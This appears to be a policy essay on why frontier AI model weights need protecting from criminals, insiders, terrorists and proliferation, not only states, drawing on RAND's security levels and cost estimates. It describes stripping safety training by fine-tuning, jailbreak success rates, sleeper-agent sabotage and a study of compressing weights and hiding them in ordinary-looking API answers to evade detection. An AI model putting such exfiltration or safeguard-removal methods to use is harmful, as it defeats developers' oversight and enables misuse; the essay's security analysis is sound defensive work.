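# Reasons to protect frontier AI model weights other than Chinese espionage

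## What stealing a model means, and the reasons given for preventing it

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and gradually adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. The finished weights are stored in one or more files, which already ran to terabytes for the frontier models of 2024 (those at or near the highest capability at the time). A computer that loads these files, with some fairly ordinary software, can answer questions, write programs and work through long tasks as the developer's own servers do.

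The weights file is worth stealing because it costs a great deal to produce and little to run. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. A thief still needs chips, some engineering skill and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and could be inferred from them.

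### Which safeguards a thief escapes

Developers who keep a model's weights private let customers use it only through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Every request therefore passes through the developer's own machines. The developer can ask customers who they are, scan requests and answers for dangerous content, look for suspicious patterns of use and ban accounts. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests. These measures are called safeguards.

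A thief can escape most of a developer's safeguards by running the model somewhere else. Account bans, filters and monitoring all operate on the developer's servers, and the weights work without them. The thief also gets the model's trained refusals, which are part of the weights, but these can be removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Further training, called fine-tuning, can undo the refusals, sometimes even when the new training material is harmless, and people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The review concludes that enough fine-tuning will remove any model's safeguards, so a developer can only make the work tedious.

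Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable defence, because a thief cannot unlock what the model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which this protected against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also have weakened useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues mention an attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss models that did not work. They also leave open whether filtering can remove skill at attacking computers without removing the closely related skill of defending them.

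A developer cannot recall copied weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one sycophantic and apt to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because the weights are public and, by Casper and colleagues' count, people were downloading them more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

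All this evidence comes from weights that developers chose to publish. A stolen model would probably be more dangerous, since closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation, customers or legal department to worry about. But a thief may also keep the weights private, which could limit the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one leading model that leaked.

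### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its team consulted about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. Some are everyday hacking, such as exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, tampering with a supplier's code, and armed break-ins. One of the cheapest tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of any computer an employee plugs it into.

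RAND then sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by what they can bring to a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop the attacker category of the same number and includes all the measures of the levels below it. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, gave plainer examples of the attackers in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The table draws on both the report and the interview.

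| Level | What the attacker can spend | Example of an attacker | One defence at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A teenager running scripts from the internet against many sites | A second proof of identity at login |
| OC2 / SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
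| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | A ransomware gang, or a researcher who decides to take the model | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4 / SL4 | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | A state-sponsored group after commercial secrets | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the store |
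| OC5 / SL5 | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations a leading cyber power ranks above all others | Weights, outside production use, on a network with no outside connection |

Criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees are all in OC3. RAND grouped them because defending against each costs roughly the same, though it acknowledges that the specific measures only partly overlap. Chinese state operations belong in OC4 and OC5. On this scale, choosing which thieves to defend against therefore also means choosing how much to spend on security.

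The scale rests on expert judgement. Experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but disagreed sharply about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Each of RAND's scores gives the rough chance that one operation succeeds. If a hundred gangs try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is much higher than the chance for any single gang. This matters more for criminals than for OC5, which includes only a handful of operations.

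RAND has not replaced the framework. A June 2024 revision added acknowledgments and appendix material, and corrected formatting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reprinted the 2024 attacker and security definitions, extended the scheme to research know-how, and relabelled the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. RAND said in 2024 that SL5, the highest level, was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the AI companies, has since written a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with a target of 2028 or 2029.

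RAND describes its categories in numbers of people, weeks and dollars, but those numbers have become a less reliable guide to which attackers belong in each category. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, now expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. Because RAND defined each category by what an operation is comparable to, a lone hacker whose AI tools do the work of ten professionals would arguably already count as OC3.

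### The China argument

The usual reason given in Washington for guarding weights is that the Chinese state will steal them. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Cipher Brief opinion essay published before the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, argues that the best targets are models that American companies use internally and have not released. Chinese forces could immediately use a stolen model, for instance to find unknown software flaws to use against American infrastructure. Chinese developers could also use it for AI research, and could train smaller, cheaper models on its answers, a technique called distillation. That would let them get around American limits on chip exports, profit from billions of dollars of American investment, and then undercut American companies on price.

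The essay also raises the risk of sabotage. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that pass safety tests and misbehave later, and an intruder with access to a training run might plant similar behavior in a system meant for the US military. RAND's security levels are meant to prevent theft and copying, and RAND left tampering outside its scope.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) argues that if Beijing reaches artificial general intelligence first, through its own work or through espionage and sabotage, it could gain a "strategic monopoly on global power". Secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months, so waiting for proof of a theft means starting too late. He wants government-audited facilities and federal clearances for the riskiest models, similar to those for nuclear sites.

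The argument is strongest for a company whose models can do most of its AI research, and Thiergart and colleagues build their draft standard around that case. Such a model is valuable mainly for the research it does inside the company. A state that copied it would make faster progress as well as gain the product, and would have reason to wreck the model if it could not copy it.

Without that step, the claim that theft saves years looks weaker. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that stolen models might give an attacker years of advantage, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological lead. But The Cipher Brief essay itself put China only seven to ten months behind. A rival that close cannot save years by copying one model, unless the model speeds up its later development. It would also need enough chips to run the stolen model as a researcher at scale,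 and export controls restrict those chips.

Official complaints have meanwhile shifted towards distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models through ordinary customer channels and saving much time and money by doing so. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Both documents support the argument that China has a motive to copy American models, but they weaken the case for securing the weights in response, because that does little to stop distillation. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attack vectors, but the defences against it are limits on use.

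Rodriguez also raised the objection that a stolen model soon falls behind the next generation. Nevo accepted that this matters in a contest between countries, but he mainly worried about somebody using a model "to do something terrible", and the company having a better model a few months later makes no difference to that risk.

### Four other reasons

Criminals might steal weights for money. They could sell them, demand a ransom for not publishing them, or run the model themselves for fraud and hacking, with no provider able to close their account. Nevo describes financial gain as the usual motive among less capable attackers, and amusement as a surprisingly common second. Many criminal groups already steal intellectual property and install ransomware.

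Insiders are employees, contractors and partners with legitimate access, who may leak weights out of conviction, for a bribe or under threat. In Nevo's example, fifty people can read the weights and a company is 98 per cent sure that each of them will not leak. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98 per cent is illustrative and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently, but it shows how quickly the risk grows as more people get access.

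Terrorists might use a model without safeguards to plan an attack they could not manage alone. Nevo is most concerned about biological weapons. Some people are willing to try to cause such harm. Within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone had published ChaosGPT, a program that gave the model the goal of destroying humanity, though it made no progress. The argument therefore depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the tools that person already has.

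The last reason, preventing proliferation, does not depend on a particular adversary. Once weights leak, anyone may end up with them, and that spread is itself the danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that because the risks of published weights cross borders and cannot be reversed, managing misuse is a shared international interest. The Chinese government could agree with that as readily as the US government.

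These reasons overlap. If an employee posts a model online, both criminals and terrorists can get it without breaking into anything.

### Three questions for each reason

The case that China might steal model weights relies on a long record of state espionage. The other reasons for protecting weights need their own evidence that the threat is real, such as a break-in, a leak, or at least an attempt by the kind of people each reason concerns. The small number of known cases could mean either that few people have tried or that those who succeeded kept quiet.

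The importance of a theft depends on how much the stolen copy adds to what these people can already get. Anyone can download capable open-weight models for free, and a criminal can often rent a better closed model or trick it past its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the equivalent measure for published models marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond existing models and other technologies. It warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

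Even if a threat is real and theft would matter, a company may not need stronger security, because its existing ordinary defences could be enough. One frontier developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), follows this reasoning. For models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it recommends security roughly at SL2, because the people who would gain most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal weights as an OC3 group could. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends SL4, provided the whole field does the same. The reasoning about weapons holds if the people who want to misuse the model must steal it themselves. If an insider or a gang can steal the weights and pass them on, SL2 is too low.

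## What stolen weights are worth to a thief without a state behind him

A criminal gang, a rival company, a terrorist group and a lone leaker would want different things from stolen weights. Some need to run the model, while others only need to have the weights. Running a frontier model is expensive, so this section starts with the costs.

### Moving the file and running it

The leading American companies keep secret how large their models are, so the best guide to their size is a large open-weight model. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is in the three-trillion class, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

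If a stolen model also has 2.8 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes. Copying it takes about six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. A thief who wants to stay unnoticed might send it at a hundredth of that speed, which would take 26 days.

To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia's H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the thief needs at least twenty. EconoTimes, in *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), put the rent for an H200 at $6.88 an hour on 28 November, up almost 15 per cent in a week. At that price, twenty cost about $99,000 a month. The older H100 holds only 80 gigabytes but rents for $2.95 an hour, so the thief would need 35, at about $74,000 a month. Developers often store each weight in half a byte, which lowers quality somewhat but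 roughly halves the number of GPUs needed and the monthly rent.

| | One byte per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 2.8 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
| Copying time at 1 gigabit per second | 6.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Copying time at 10 megabits per second | 26 days | 13 days |
| Rent for H200 chips | 20 chips, $99,000 a month | 10 chips, $50,000 a month |
| Rent for H100 chips | 35 chips, $74,000 a month | 18 chips, $38,000 a month |

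These are minimum figures. A working system also needs memory for the conversations it is handling, and somebody has to make dozens of chips work together.

RAND assumes that a lone professional hacker (OC2) can spend up to $10,000, enough to rent twenty H200s for three days. A ransomware gang (OC3) can spend up to $1 million, enough to rent them for ten months if the break-in itself cost nothing. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that capable companies can usually detect and stop attackers in the two lowest categories (OC1 and OC2). So a thief without a state behind him is most likely a well-funded gang or someone who already has access.

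### How much a thief can shrink the file

A defender who limits outgoing traffic is counting on noticing the thief during the 26 days it would take to transfer the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights first.

Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who has already broken into a server that runs the model for customers and can read the weights there, but cannot plug in a drive. The company inspects outgoing traffic and allows only as much as its customers need, so the attacker has to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to accounts the attacker controls. They give the company a fixed 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day.

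A thief can compress a model more than a company would, because he can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. A company that compresses a model to run it cheaply needs the small version to work immediately, so it rarely goes beyond a factor of four.

Brown and colleagues compressed the weights of an open model with 1.5 billion parameters to about a sixteenth of their original size. They then repaired the model using about a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01 per cent of what the developer had used in training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent, while a leading conventional method that compressed the model to the same size left it doing no better than guessing. The same share of a $200 million training run would be about $20,000, though the thief would need enough chips to train the model as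 well as run it.

They then estimated how compression by a factor of 32 would affect the theft of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, by an attacker with 200,000 accounts. Under their assumptions, if customers receive both text and images, the theft would take about 118 days without compression and less than four days with it. If customers receive only text, compression would cut the time from 6,000 days to 188 and raise the chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent.

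The evidence for such high compression is thinner than suggested by the abstract, which gives a range of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". Compressing a seven-billion-parameter model about ten times cut its MMLU score from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, although this model got only a twentieth as much repair training. The figures near 100 come from a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed little under extreme compression, but Brown and colleagues lacked the computing power to check whether it still worked. They found signs that larger models compress better, but nobody has shown this for a frontier model.

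The calculation also leaves out the break-in, which is probably the hardest step for a gang, and the risk that the company notices the compression work on its own servers. Still, if a gang did get in, compression might cut the copying time from weeks to days. In the 2.8-trillion-parameter example, storing one bit per weight would cut it from 26 days to just over three. An employee with a portable drive needs no compression, since ordinary consumer drives hold four terabytes.

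### Selling access to the model

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick list of motives written in little more than an hour, argues that selling online access to a stolen model, the most obvious way to make money from it, would not be profitable. His example is Russia, which lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. A gang would be in an even weaker position. He allows one exception, an unreleased model that is better value than anything on sale. Even then, he expects the developer to release its best model and undercut the thief, unless company bureaucracy slows it down.

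Current prices support him. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is close to the frontier, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At $10 per million, a reseller would have to sell almost ten billion output tokens a month to cover $99,000 in rent, or about 3,800 every second. Income from input tokens would lower the figure somewhat. A gang looking for buyers on criminal forums probably cannot keep its chips that busy, though a company with millions of customers can.

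But a gang would be selling a model without safeguards, and could charge criminal customers extra for that. At ten times Moonshot's price, it would need only a tenth of the sales to cover the rent.

But buyers can already get much of this free. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, and none of the biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's results are consistent with theirs. A buyer would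 pay the gang only for the difference in ability between the stolen model and the best free one.

Banerjee's argument is weakest where he assumes that a developer can respond to a theft by releasing its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. A developer holding back a model because it is dangerous cannot easily undercut a thief by putting it on general sale, so the exception Banerjee allows covers the models that criminals would want most.

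Selling access to a stolen model would therefore rarely be profitable if the model is already on the market. It might be profitable for a hacking model that the developer has withheld, but a gang that had one would probably do better to use it secretly, because any customer could inform on the gang and every customer's attack would use up software flaws that the gang could have exploited itself.

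### Selling the file, or demanding a ransom for it

A gang could avoid the cost of running the model by selling the weights. Banerjee thinks some states might pay more than $100 million, though he doubts the weights are worth that much when open-weight models are only months behind. He assumes only countries competing for the most advanced AI would buy them.

If he is right about the price, the gamble could make sense. A gang that spends $1 million on the operation and could sell the weights for $100 million breaks even if its combined chance of stealing them and finding a buyer is one in a hundred. The deal would be awkward, since the seller keeps a copy and can sell it again, and the buyer has to trust a thief about what is in the file. It would also give a state the weights, through people whom the China argument usually leaves out.

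A thief can demand a ransom without having chips to run the model or customers to sell it to. The size of the ransom depends on what the owner stands to lose, rather than on what the model is worth to a buyer. If a gang published the weights of a leading commercial model, any hosting company outside the reach of the developer's lawyers could offer the model for little more than the cost of the chips. Nevo values the weights of frontier models at hundreds of millions of dollars at least.

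Any estimate of how much a developer would pay to stop a gang from publishing its weights is a guess. The company could never be sure that the gang had deleted its copies. The threat also weakens with each new model the company releases, so the gang would have to collect quickly. A developer with a stronger model nearly ready might refuse to pay. Refusing is harder if the developer has withheld the stolen model as too dangerous, because publication would then harm other people as well as the company's sales.

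### What a rival company would gain

A rival AI company already has the chips, engineers and customers that a gang lacks, so it could run a stolen model immediately, yet it may have the least reason to steal one. Banerjee points out that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer built it. If the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, though, a thief might extract trade secrets by prompting it. A rival can also learn a good deal from a publicly sold model by distilling it through an ordinary account.

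A rival is also easier to catch and has more to lose. Banerjee suggests that developers could train their models to answer a secret phrase in a way no other model would. If a competitor's product gave that answer, the developer would know the product came from its own model.

Brown and colleagues tested a more detailed mark, a code hidden in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read the whole code after further training. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. Marks like this could deter a company with lawyers, investors and a reputation, but they would matter much less to an anonymous gang and hardly at all to a terrorist.

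Stolen weights have a different value if they belong to an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. For example, Banerjee thinks that stealing a model that makes its developer's researchers five times as productive could let a lagging country leap ahead. A large company with enough chips could benefit in the same way, but a criminal gang could not, because it does no AI research.

### Terrorists and lone leakers

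A terrorist group would need the model for only one project, and a well-resourced group could afford to rent twenty H200s for a week, which costs about $23,000. Breaking into an AI company might be beyond its abilities, since few terrorist groups are known for that kind of hacking, so it would more likely rely on a copy that someone else had leaked.

A lone leaker has the lowest costs of all, because the leaker pays for an upload and the people who download the weights supply the hardware. The motive might be a belief that AI should be open to everyone, a grudge against an employer, or amusement.

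Banerjee thinks activists devoted to open-source software are very unlikely to steal a model, because people with limited skills would first have to hack into an AI company. Even if AI tools made that possible, he would worry more about states. But he overlooks employees, who would not have to hack in. He also overlooks that a leaker is worse than a state in one way, because a leaker lacks a state's reasons to keep a stolen model secret. Banerjee notes that a government would probably do so, since publishing the model would reveal the theft, cause a diplomatic row and prompt AI companies to tighten their security.

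### Why not simply wait?

Anyone who wants to use a frontier model without safeguards can wait until a free model is just as good, which is cheaper than stealing the frontier model.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no stronger open-weight model released, the gap had grown to 93 days. Earlier open-weight releases he lists were 71 to 130 days behind on the day they came out.

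The wait for open-weight models to catch up is longer in hacking, the ability a criminal gang cares about most. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 160, between OpenAI's models of March (157) and April (162). That puts it six to seven months behind, though some of the scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a slightly shorter gap for two earlier open-weight models, which performed like closed models released four to seven months before them.

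A free model can already do expensive hacking work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and turned it into a working attack on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page to be attacked.

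A gang could spend up to a million dollars and several months breaking into one of the industry's best-defended companies, at the risk of prison, or it could wait and legally download an equivalent model within about half a year. Hosting companies will run the downloaded model for a fee, so the gang wouldn't need to rent its own chips. The advantage from a stolen model is also temporary. On Epoch's estimate, a gang that spent the full million stealing a publicly available model would gain a lead of about six months in hacking, at roughly $5,000 a day.

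This is a good argument against stealing a model already on the market for one's own use, but it is much weaker against the other motives. A blackmailer relies on the owner's fear of publication, and someone who leaks on principle wants this particular model to be public. A gang that hopes to sell the weights to a state only needs a buyer who wants them quickly.

Even for thieves who want to use the model, the published lags probably understate the head start they would gain. Raschka counts from the day a closed model was released to the public, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief inside the company's network can take the newest model there, released or not. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, still scored slightly lower on Epoch's index. A thief who took Mythos Preview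 on the day of the announcement would have been more than four months ahead of everyone waiting for a free equivalent, and one who took it earlier would have had a longer lead.

Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* put open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be closer to what a thief would notice in practice.

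In hacking, a head start of a few months can be very valuable. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano and colleagues. A gang with a stolen copy could have looked for the same flaws before they were fixed. Once everyone has the model, defenders have it too, and the easy targets start to disappear. For a ransomware gang, that head start might be well worth $5,000 a day.

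Events since then are consistent with this. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. That was about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. But closed models had similar skills by then, and defenders were using them to search for flaws, so we can't tell from the timing alone what the open-weight model contributed.

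Terrorists, unlike other thieves, can usually wait. A plan for a biological attack does not lose its value in half a year, as an unpatched software flaw does. Stealing a released model is therefore useful to them mainly if the makers of open-weight models never publish an equivalent, for instance because they leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

Waiting also works only if a few companies keep giving away their best models. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks, as Maier describes, so the strongest open-weight model overall is less useful to hackers than it could have been. EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on access to advanced chips could delay Z.ai's next model into 2027 and stretch Moonshot's "release gap" from six months to twelve or longer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*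 (2026) treats the long-run position of open models as a matter of economics more than ability, since only real revenue attracts further investment.

The lag of open-weight models shows no clear trend so far. AISI put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 (listed on its *Open-weight models* page) and at four months for the period since January 2026. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, people waiting for open weights would depend on American developers. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's count, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

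## The argument against letting the weights spread to anyone

Supporters of nonproliferation argue that a dangerous model becomes riskier with every extra copy, whoever has it, because nobody can take a copy back, any holder may pass it on, and the harm depends mostly on the least careful holder. A company that follows this argument doesn't have to guess who will try to steal the weights, as it would if it planned around the motives of the thieves in the previous section.

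### What each extra copy adds

People on both sides of the debate over open-weight models agree that released weights cannot be recalled. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting such models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied that released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

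A company that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but it loses that choice if the weights are stolen or leaked. The choice is useful while nobody knows how much harm the model could do, and much less useful once a freely available model can do the same things.

Small risks add up across holders as they did across the fifty employees in Nevo's example. Suppose each holder has a one in 1,000 chance of seriously misusing a model in a given year. The middle column of the table gives the chance that at least one does, if they act independently.

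| Holders | Chance of at least one misuse, holders independent | Same average risk, but all depend on whether the model can help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and the totals depend heavily on the assumption that each holder's risk is independent. All the holders have the same model, so if it is useless for building a weapon, it is useless to every one of them. The right-hand column assumes a nine in ten chance that the model cannot help with a serious attack at all. In the remaining case, each holder has a one in 100 chance of misusing it. A single holder poses the same risk as before, but the total never passes 10 per cent, however many people have the file. Once a model has thousands of holders, the main uncertainty is what it can do.

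The formula also assumes that every holder is equally likely to misuse the model. If nine of ten holders each have a one in 10,000 chance of misusing it and the tenth has a one in ten chance, the total risk is about 10 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the one careless or hostile holder, so making the other nine more careful would barely reduce it. Theft is a bad way for the weights to start spreading, because the first new holder is someone willing to commit a crime.

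The number of holders can also grow after a theft. If each holder passes the file to an average of 0.5 other people, one theft eventually leads to an average of two holders. If each passes it to an average of 0.9, the total is ten, and at one or more the expected number has no limit. A spy agency that hoards its copy passes it to almost no one, while someone who posts the file on a public site passes it to thousands.

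Biosafety researchers make a similar calculation with better data. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that the risk from one laboratory in one year is probably low, but the risk across many laboratories and years is much higher. There were more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, although these caused few deaths. In 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. An inspector could visit all 14, but nobody could list everyone who has a copy of a model's weights after they have been on the internet for a week.

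### Why rivals might agree

The best-known case for nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect the United States and China to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Such a threat can work on a government, which has data centres and cities to lose, but it is much weaker against a small group that hides or whose members are willing to die.

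The United States and China share an interest in keeping model weights from terrorists. Terrorists with a stolen American model could attack Shanghai as easily as New York, so each country benefits when the other's companies secure their weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this with nuclear security, where the United States benefits if Russia keeps track of its own nuclear material.

The shared interest is limited, because Beijing may want American weights kept from terrorists and still want to steal them itself. Security that stops a gang but not a state would suit it best, and the three men themselves put stopping terrorists ahead of stopping superpowers.

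The deterrence half of their paper is also contested. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He gives 60 per cent to China then sabotaging American projects badly enough to delay them six months, and 60 per cent to Washington then backing down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The case for keeping weights from terrorists doesn't depend on this number, because both governments would be better off if no terrorist had a model that could help make a pandemic, even if neither ever sabotaged the other's data centres.

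Some people on both sides accept this. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of an unofficial US–China dialogue discuss working together against misuse. Kyle Chan calls preventing such attacks a shared national interest, and Qi Haotian broadly agrees. Yet Chan proposes common rules on dangerous outputs, shared information about attackers and emergency hotlines, none of which would secure weights. Qi also warns that broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities could hold back poorer countries.

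The Cold War offers a loose precedent. US defence secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union then formed what Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls a "tacit partnership" to limit the spread, which led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

The timing of that treaty is less encouraging. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the treaty with the earlier Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If that is right, an AI agreement may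 have to wait until neither country thinks it can win the race. An agreement among the leading countries would also set them apart from the rest, a division that critics of the nuclear treaty have long objected to.

### Does the comparison with fissile material hold?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare advanced chips, rather than weights, with the plutonium and enriched uranium in bombs. They treat weights as sensitive information to keep secret. This makes sense, because an inspector can detect a plutonium theft when the owner's stock weighs less than the records show, but copying a weights file leaves the original in place. Any number of people can also run copies of the same model, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium.

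Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to the nuclear comparison for chips too. A nuclear cartel works because its members control something nobody else can get without them. They argue that AI has no equivalent, since smugglers already move advanced chips into China and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of an AI model rises gradually with its quality. AI is also useful almost everywhere, so restricting it sacrifices far more benefits than restricting nuclear weapons does.

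An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts AI with nuclear power. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so inspectors have a clear line to police. Nobody has found such a line between peaceful and military AI. A model that can find software flaws for a bank to fix can also find flaws for a criminal gang to exploit.

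*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the analogy between AI and nuclear technology by comparing their supply chains. Each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. Governments could therefore focus on five to ten of the largest AI companies.

That argument holds for training a frontier model but not for running a stolen copy. By the previous section's estimate, about twenty chips are enough to run one, and anyone can rent them. But if chip controls do stop terrorists from training their own model, they can only get one by obtaining weights that somebody else has trained. So the concentration of the chip industry strengthens the case for guarding weights, at least while training stays expensive.

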